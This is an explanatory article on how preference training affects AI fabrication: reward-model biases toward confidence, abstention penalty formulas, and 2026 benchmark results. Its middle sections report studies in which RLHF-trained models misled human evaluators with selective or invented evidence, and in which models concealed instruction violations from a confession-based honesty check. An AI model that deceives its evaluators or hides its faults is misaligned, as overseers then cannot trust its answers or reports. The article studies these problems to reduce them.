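The oldest evidence is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a source text. But InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3 in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, and a chart in the same paper shows that the model made up information less often after the first stage than after the second. The improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF reversed part of it.

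In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) isolated the preference stage. They started from a Llama 2 70B model fine-tuned on human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs ranked by how well each answer followed the instruction. The fine-tuned model ranked the answers in place of human raters. An automatic judge preferred the new model's answers 73% of the time, but false claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. True claims also rose, from 21.1 to 24.6, because the biographies were 22% longer. The share of claims that were true fell only from 44.7% to 42.3%, and on a set of general factual requests it rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the extra false claims to rewards that favour long, detailed answers.

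Wei and colleagues included RLHF as a baseline for TruthRL. The table shows right / wrong / abstained per 100 questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG, no documents | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 36.7 / 35.3 / 28.0 |
| Natural Questions, no documents | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 60.8 / 15.9 |
| HotpotQA, no documents | 34.0 / 53.9 / 12.1 | 17.9 / 57.3 / 24.8 |
| MuSiQue, no documents | 10.5 / 64.7 / 24.8 | 5.0 / 77.8 / 17.2 |
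| Average, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 |
| Average, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5 |

Without documents, wrong answers rose on average even though the model abstained more often. Right answers fell, and nearly halved on Natural Questions. With documents, right answers rose and wrong ones fell. Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers changed by only about one point in either setting. The developers of both models had already applied preference training, so these figures measure the effect of adding more of it.

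The content of the preferences seems to matter more than the training procedure. Another baseline in the same study, RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback), trains the reward model to favour refusals on questions outside the model's knowledge. Llama trained this way gave 34.7% wrong answers and 24.9% right ones without documents, better than RLHF on both counts. Chaduvula and colleagues similarly write that preference training can reinforce hallucination when the judgements behind it favour fluent, confident answers over accurate ones.

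### What raters can't check, and what they mark down

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Llama 2 7B answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was right, too little time to read the whole passage.

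The researchers trained the model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT). One reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. After the model was trained against this reward model, the share of its answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%.

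A second reward model imitated human judgements of this particular task. Training with it raised the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% and their overall error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The people who supplied those judgements had no time limit, so hurried labelling can't be the whole explanation. The trained model earned reward by defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle errors of reasoning.

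Raters may miss an invented detail, but they can easily see an expression of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

In the human comparisons behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters disliked doubt but did not favour explicit certainty. The difference in the data is much smaller than the difference in the reward model's scores, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

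In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models consistently favoured answers with high confidence scores, even when raters had rejected the answer. They compared identical copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. Models trained with PPO then mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale. Their accuracy generally improved, but their calibration got worse.

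Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top-ranked model on a standard reward-model benchmark. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

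Length bias has changed more. Several newer reward models penalise long answers, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A preference for confidence therefore fits current reward models better than the explanation Lin and colleagues gave in 2024.

The bias against doubt depends partly on what raters look for. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge), and they suspect this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

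### How a bonus for confidence lowers the threshold

Suppose a developer adds a reward model's score to the three-way reward. Suppose also that this score is higher by b for a confident answer than for an abstention, whether or not the answer is right. If the model has probability p of being right, answering now earns on average

p − (1 − p) · λ + b

and abstaining still earns 0. Answering therefore pays when

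p > (λ − b) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and b = 0.4, the answering threshold falls from 50% to 30%. To restore the original threshold, the developer must raise the penalty from λ to λ + b(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Threshold with b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 1 | Penalty needed to cancel b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 50% | 4.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 80% | 13 |

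This correction requires knowing b, which is difficult because a reward model's scale is arbitrary. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, plain openings scored 5.89 points more than hedges. If abstentions scored like those hedges, giving the reward model a weight of 0.1 would make b 0.59 and, at λ = 1, the threshold 21%. At a weight of 0.17 there would be no threshold, and the model would do best by always answering.

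The bonus can also grow during training. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of the model's wrong answers as it became more persuasive. If the reward model's scores rise in the same way, a penalty that was large enough at the start will be too small later.

Hedged answers are even more vulnerable to human-feedback training than abstentions. Many verifiers give a hedged answer the same score as a plain one, so even a slight preference for plain answers in the human feedback makes it better to drop the hedge at every value of p.

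GRPO can make this worse. If all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, the verifier gives each of them −λ, so the only differences in reward come from the reward model. GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, which cancels the weight the developer gave the reward model. The most appealing wrong answer therefore gets the same advantage at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1. Such a group would have no effect on training under the three-way reward alone, but with the reward model added, it trains the model towards the wrong answer that people would like best. This follows from the formula, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how often such groups occur. In the birthday example, they are the majority.

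### Adding the rewards or making one depend on the other

The simplest way to combine the penalty with a human-feedback reward is a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues at Meta did this with a relevance term, using a language model instead of human raters. Wang and colleagues tested a similar term, a judge's preference, by changing its weight. They first weighted full factual support and checklist coverage equally, then moved a tenth of the total weight from coverage to the judge's preference.

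| Model | Weight on preference | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 25.8% | 48.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1 | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.1 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 5.8% |

The preference term improved all three measures for Qwen. For DeepSeek, it slightly improved creative writing but lowered the share of fully supported answers by almost 12 points. The same weights can therefore suit one model and not another, so a developer has to measure the trade-off each time.

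Another option is a factuality gate, which counts the preference reward only if the verifier accepts the answer. In the simple case, a right answer earns 1 + b, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. The threshold becomes

λ / (1 + λ + b)

With λ = 1 and b = 0.4, this is 42%, much closer to the intended 50% than the 30% from a plain sum. The gate also solves the problem of GRPO groups that contain only wrong answers, because the reward model no longer ranks one falsehood above another.

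For short answers with a reliable answer key, a gate therefore looks like the better choice. For long answers, a gate can remove all the credit for usefulness because of a single unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying coverage by factual support gave poor results on tasks unlike the training data, as did rewarding support alone, though their main comparison gives no figures for it. *Baichuan-M3* reverses the gate, weakening the factuality penalty until the answer does its task well.

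### Mixing the data or separating the stages

Developers can also keep the two signals in separate preference pairs. Lin and colleagues sampled several answers to each request that called for facts, then paired the answer that had the highest share of true claims with the one that had the lowest. They discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. The table compares DPO on these factuality pairs, the original helpfulness pairs and both together. Win rates are measured against the model trained on human answers and helpfulness pairs.

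| Fine-tuning | DPO pairs | Win rate | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | None | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Human answers | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Human answers | Factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Human answers | Both | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Own answers to factual requests | None | 29.1% | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| Own answers to factual requests | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 24.0 / 28.7 |
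| Own answers to factual requests | Both | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

After fine-tuning on human answers, training on helpfulness pairs added 8.2 false claims per biography. Adding factuality pairs reduced the number by 4.7, a little over half of that increase, without lowering the win rate. Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the factuality pairs by a weighted sum of the two scores. The share of true claims was almost the same, at 45.1% compared with 44.9%, and the win rate was slightly lower, at 50.1%.

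The choice of requests for the factuality pairs mattered more. When Lin and colleagues drew the pairs from all requests, including those for stories and opinions, the share of true claims rose to 46.8%, but the win rate fell to 46.8%.

The fine-tuning stage had a larger effect on false claims than the factuality pairs did. In the last three rows of the table, the model learned from its own answers to factual requests and from human answers to everything else, so fine-tuning introduced fewer facts that it didn't know. This advantage mostly remained after the helpfulness stage, with 28.7 false claims per biography compared with 35.0. But the helpfulness stage still added about nine false claims per biography, so an early factuality stage doesn't prevent later training from adding them.

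Putting the factuality stage last avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues applied their binary reward to Qwen3-8B after general post-training, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the correct answers the model already gave. As described earlier, the model then abstained much more often, with little loss of general answer quality. This suggests that a late factuality stage can overcome a reluctance to abstain, at least in a model of this size. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that further helpfulness training could bring back some of the false claims.

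### Correcting the reward model

If the reward model is the source of the bias, a developer can try to correct the model before combining it with a penalty. Leng and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they made two versions of each answer in a preference pair, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one. Using this reward model in PPO reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with ordinary PPO.

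The second method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the reward:

r = r₀ + 2 · (r₀ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.5 above the average gains 0.4 if the model reports 90% confidence and loses 0.4 if it reports 10%. For an answer 0.5 below the average, the gain and loss swap.

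Neither method needs an answer key, which keeps costs down, but both treat a high score from the reward model as a sign that the answer is right. If a falsehood persuaded the reward model, the language model would earn more by stating it with 90% confidence than with less. These methods can correct a general preference for high stated confidence, but not the kind of error that Wen and colleagues found.

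Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal state instead. They find a direction associated with hedging by averaging the difference between the model's states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then remove that direction before the model computes its score. This reduced the bias in all five reward models without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general benchmark.

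After the correction, the reward models still preferred direct answers when they ranked the right answer above the wrong one, but preferred hedged answers when they ranked the two incorrectly. This is close to what a developer would want, because it rewards directness mainly where the reward model has some basis for it. In the threshold formula, the correction should reduce b, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

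### A separate reward for honesty

A single reward for the answer still has to balance truth against everything else people want. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the main answer, a system message asks the model for a report, called a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the report, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. Admitting a fault can therefore raise the report's reward without lowering the answer's.

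OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, apparently counting all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had broken instructions in 40% of responses, for example, it would have concealed or missed about one violation in nine.

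In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, for both its answers and its confessions. The main answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI attributes this to an honest account usually being easier to produce than a consistent false one. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept.

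The main weakness for fabrication is that a model can confess only to errors it can recognise. Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession might reveal that a birthday was a guess, but probably not that a misconception learned from the training data is false. OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour and do not prevent it. The reward for the main answer is unchanged, so the other rewards still determine how confident the model must be before it answers. Users still see the false answer unless the developer acts on the confession.

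### Would users accept more abstentions?

Wei Xing predicts that users would dislike the extra abstentions, and RLHF trains models on such dislikes. If people rate "I don't know" poorly, a developer who cancels the bonus b is overriding what they prefer, at least when they give the rating. That rating can't account for harm from an error the user discovers later.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people use expressions of doubt when mistakes are penalised. Participants played a trivia game about little-known capital cities with an AI agent. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 if they chose to look up the answer. These scores match the three-way reward with λ = 1, but here they apply to the user.

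When Marvin sounded sure only of right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants learned within about 20 rounds to rely on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged answers about 1% of the time. In two other versions of the game, Marvin's confidence didn't match its accuracy in five of the first 20 rounds but was reliable for the remaining 30.

| Marvin's early mistakes | Participants' accuracy in the early rounds | In the later rounds |
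|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers stated with confidence | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging did more harm at first than false confidence, but participants recovered from it fully. They did not fully recover from false confidence, even though Marvin made no further mistakes of that kind. In a separate test, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. A model that leaves out its doubts therefore has much the same effect as one that claims to be sure.

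This answers only part of Xing's objection. Each version of the game had 25 participants, all from the United States, and looking up an answer took no time. Participants couldn't switch to a rival chatbot that answers everything, as a real user could. The experiment is good evidence that people can use well-placed doubt, but weaker evidence that they would choose a product that expresses it.

One reply to Xing is that models don't need to abstain equally often in every setting. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a system prompt or further training to require less certainty for entertainment and more for critical tasks. Wei and colleagues let "deployment needs" determine how much an abstention counts in their truthfulness score. Training for a trivia chatbot could then keep a small bonus for answering, while training for a medical one could remove the bonus and use a larger penalty. This would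 limit the extra abstentions to settings where users have more reason to want them.

To make this work, developers would have to collect preferences separately for different uses, or correct for the stakes afterwards. Otherwise, a reward model trained on ratings from all kinds of conversation could favour confidence in medical advice because raters preferred it in casual chat. The language model would also have to follow the stated standard, and early evidence on this is mildly encouraging. When Ouyang and colleagues told models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, their RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was worse at following the instruction. Human feedback can thus make a model more responsive to an explicit rule about abstaining, even if it discourages abstention without one.

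## Do current models fabricate less, and are training penalties the reason?

On hard factual questions, the leading models of late 2026 give fewer false answers than those of a year earlier. Part of the improvement comes from more correct answers and part from less guessing, and the split differs between developers. It is much less clear whether training penalties caused the drop in guessing.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

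The most useful scores come from AA-Omniscience, because the testing company that owns it, Artificial Analysis, puts the same questions to most major models. Jackson and colleagues explain that an automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, then filters out any that are ambiguous or too easy for frontier models. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

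Models answer from memory, without documents or tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. It also states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it works like a three-way reward with λ = 1. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly.

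In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised faulty ones and added new ones, leaving 3,000. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average, but hallucination rates can differ a lot between versions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on the new ones, while its accuracy barely changed. The revisions may explain this, since a few faulty questions could cause a large share of the errors of a model that rarely guesses. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

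### Scores in late 2026

The table shows results per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives accuracy and hallucination rates for the two Gemini models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it gives a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies 12 wrong answers.

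| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

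The row for GPT-6.2 Astra contains ranges because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the model's hallucination rate but no figure for its accuracy. It ranks the model's accuracy second, behind that of Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about 14 times Argon's, but it gives only about six times as many wrong answers, because it gives 31 more right answers and so has fewer questions left to get wrong. Very small models can also have low rates. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, presumably because it abstained on almost everything.

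Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is at least roughly three times the credit for a right one. Opus 5.5 gives only about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 12 or 13 more wrong ones, so it scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty is less than about half the credit.

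In earlier tests, few models abstained often. Of the 36 models in the 2025 paper, only one attempted fewer than 65% of the questions. Argon gives a clearly right or wrong answer to about half.

### Three developers, three routes

The original question set allows a comparison over a longer period. In the next table, the figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus come from the 2025 paper and the rest from later tests on the same benchmark. Some entries are derived from the published accuracy, rate or net score.

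| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 59% | 92% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24 |

The share of questions that OpenAI's models answered wrongly fell in two stages. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 49% to 38% because the newer model knew more, even though the hallucination rate rose. In the second stage, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Astra had kept guessing at the old rate, it would have answered about 34% of questions wrongly instead of 19%. So about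 15 points of the 19-point drop came from guessing less and 4 from knowing more.

That decline in guessing has not continued. On version 1.1, the hallucination rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may still give fewer wrong answers, because it is more accurate and a model's hallucination rate rises when it learns the answers to questions it used to abstain on.

Greater knowledge can't explain Google's improvement. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but Artificial Analysis found that accuracy also fell slightly, from 56% to 55%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that Argon gave 5 fewer right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14 fewer wrong ones. If the two models know about the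 same amount, Argon withheld answers that had roughly a one-in-four chance of being right. Withholding them is worthwhile whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a third of the credit for a right answer.

Carbon then regained accuracy. For every 100 questions on version 1.1, it gave 10 more right answers than Argon and 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

Anthropic's models changed in nearly the opposite way. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy rose by 31 points, but wrong answers fell by only 7 because the newer model guessed at a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer. If Fable 5.1 had guessed at the older model's rate of 49%, it would have given about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 24.

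The 2025 figures may make the improvement look larger than it was. Jackson and colleagues used frontier models of the time to check that the questions were hard, so the test contains more of the facts those models happened to miss. This would lower the older models' accuracy more than the newer models', but it wouldn't explain why Google's models guess so much less often.

### What developers say about the training

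The scores alone can't show whether Google and OpenAI reduced guessing with a penalty, and the public descriptions of training are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Any of the three could reduce false answers. Pretraining could add knowledge, reinforcement learning could include a penalty for errors, and alignment work could help the model follow the test's instruction to abstain when unsure.

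The description of Gemini 3.1 Pro's training makes its improvement harder to explain. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, and that its model card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Shi and colleagues found that training on mathematics makes models stop saying "I don't know" if only correct answers earn a reward. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than its predecessor, so either Google's reward gave some credit for abstaining or another part of the training outweighed this effect.

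The companies' research and evaluations suggest that they are interested in penalties. In a 2025 preprint, OpenAI blamed fabrication on scoring systems that reward guessing, and Anthropic has used an evaluation that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A company that scores its models this way has an obvious reason to train them this way too, but it could use the score only to choose between finished models.

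*Baichuan-M3* describes its medical model in far more detail, including the penalty's formula and measured effect. If similar details were available for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, outsiders could judge how much a penalty contributed.

Public rankings also give developers a reason to reduce guessing, whatever method they use. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its overall Intelligence Index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on the share of questions a model leaves unanswered or answers only partly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Compared with Opus 5.5, Argon gains 2.3 index points from its lower hallucination rate and loses about 1.7 from its lower accuracy.

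Under this weighting, a model that already knows a lot can learn more, make no new errors and still score slightly lower. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every 100, where it had previously abstained. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 index points. But its 12 wrong answers would now be 60% of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 57% of 21, which would subtract 0.14 points.

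### Search, reasoning and prompting

The models had no search tools, so search can't explain any of these scores. Search may well reduce fabrication further in everyday products, where a model can look up a fact it doesn't know, but AA-Omniscience can't measure that. The test also doesn't cover long answers, where a model can add false details to a correct main point.

Longer reasoning is also an unlikely cause. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate of 57% to 59% at each of its three highest settings. GPT-6 Astra had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet used fewer tokens per task across the wider index. More reasoning by itself doesn't seem to stop a model from guessing, but these comparisons don't rule out a benefit from better reasoning, such as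 checking a remembered date against another fact.

Prompting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every model gets the same instruction to abstain unless confident, but some may follow it better than others, which could explain the gaps between them. A model might abstain often on this test and still guess when a user asks the same question without mentioning confidence. Its low fabrication rate on the test would then overstate how much its everyday behaviour had changed.

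The remaining explanation, a change in the model's default willingness to guess, fits Google's results best. A three-way reward, fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, or a reward model less biased towards confidence could each produce this change, and the scores would look much the same in each case.

Side effects are also weak evidence that training penalties are the reason. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to omit key facts when answering questions about code, and scored 14 points lower on that test. A penalty on false claims can make a model leave things out. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models use fewer output tokens, and training for brevity could have had the same effect.

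### Comparisons that could identify the cause

Kalai and colleagues made two OpenAI models answer SimpleQA questions without abstaining. The same test on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon would show whether Argon can answer fewer questions correctly or only abstains more often. If Argon got about 55% right when told never to abstain, its abstentions would explain the 5-point gap in accuracy.

An evaluator could test the effect of prompting by removing the instruction to abstain, then running the same questions with several stated penalties. If a model fabricates much more without the instruction, it has mainly learned to follow that instruction, whereas a model that still fabricates rarely is more cautious by default. Neither result would show how the model was trained, since a three-way reward could teach either behaviour.

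To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers need to train two copies of the same model on the same questions and penalise wrong answers in only one of them. Wei and colleagues came close to this with TruthRL, whose two-way and three-way rewards differed only in how they scored abstentions. Their results make a similar effect in frontier models plausible, but don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's or Argon's improvement came from such a reward. Outsiders can run the forced-answer and prompting tests on any model they can query, but only the developer of a closed model can train the second copy.
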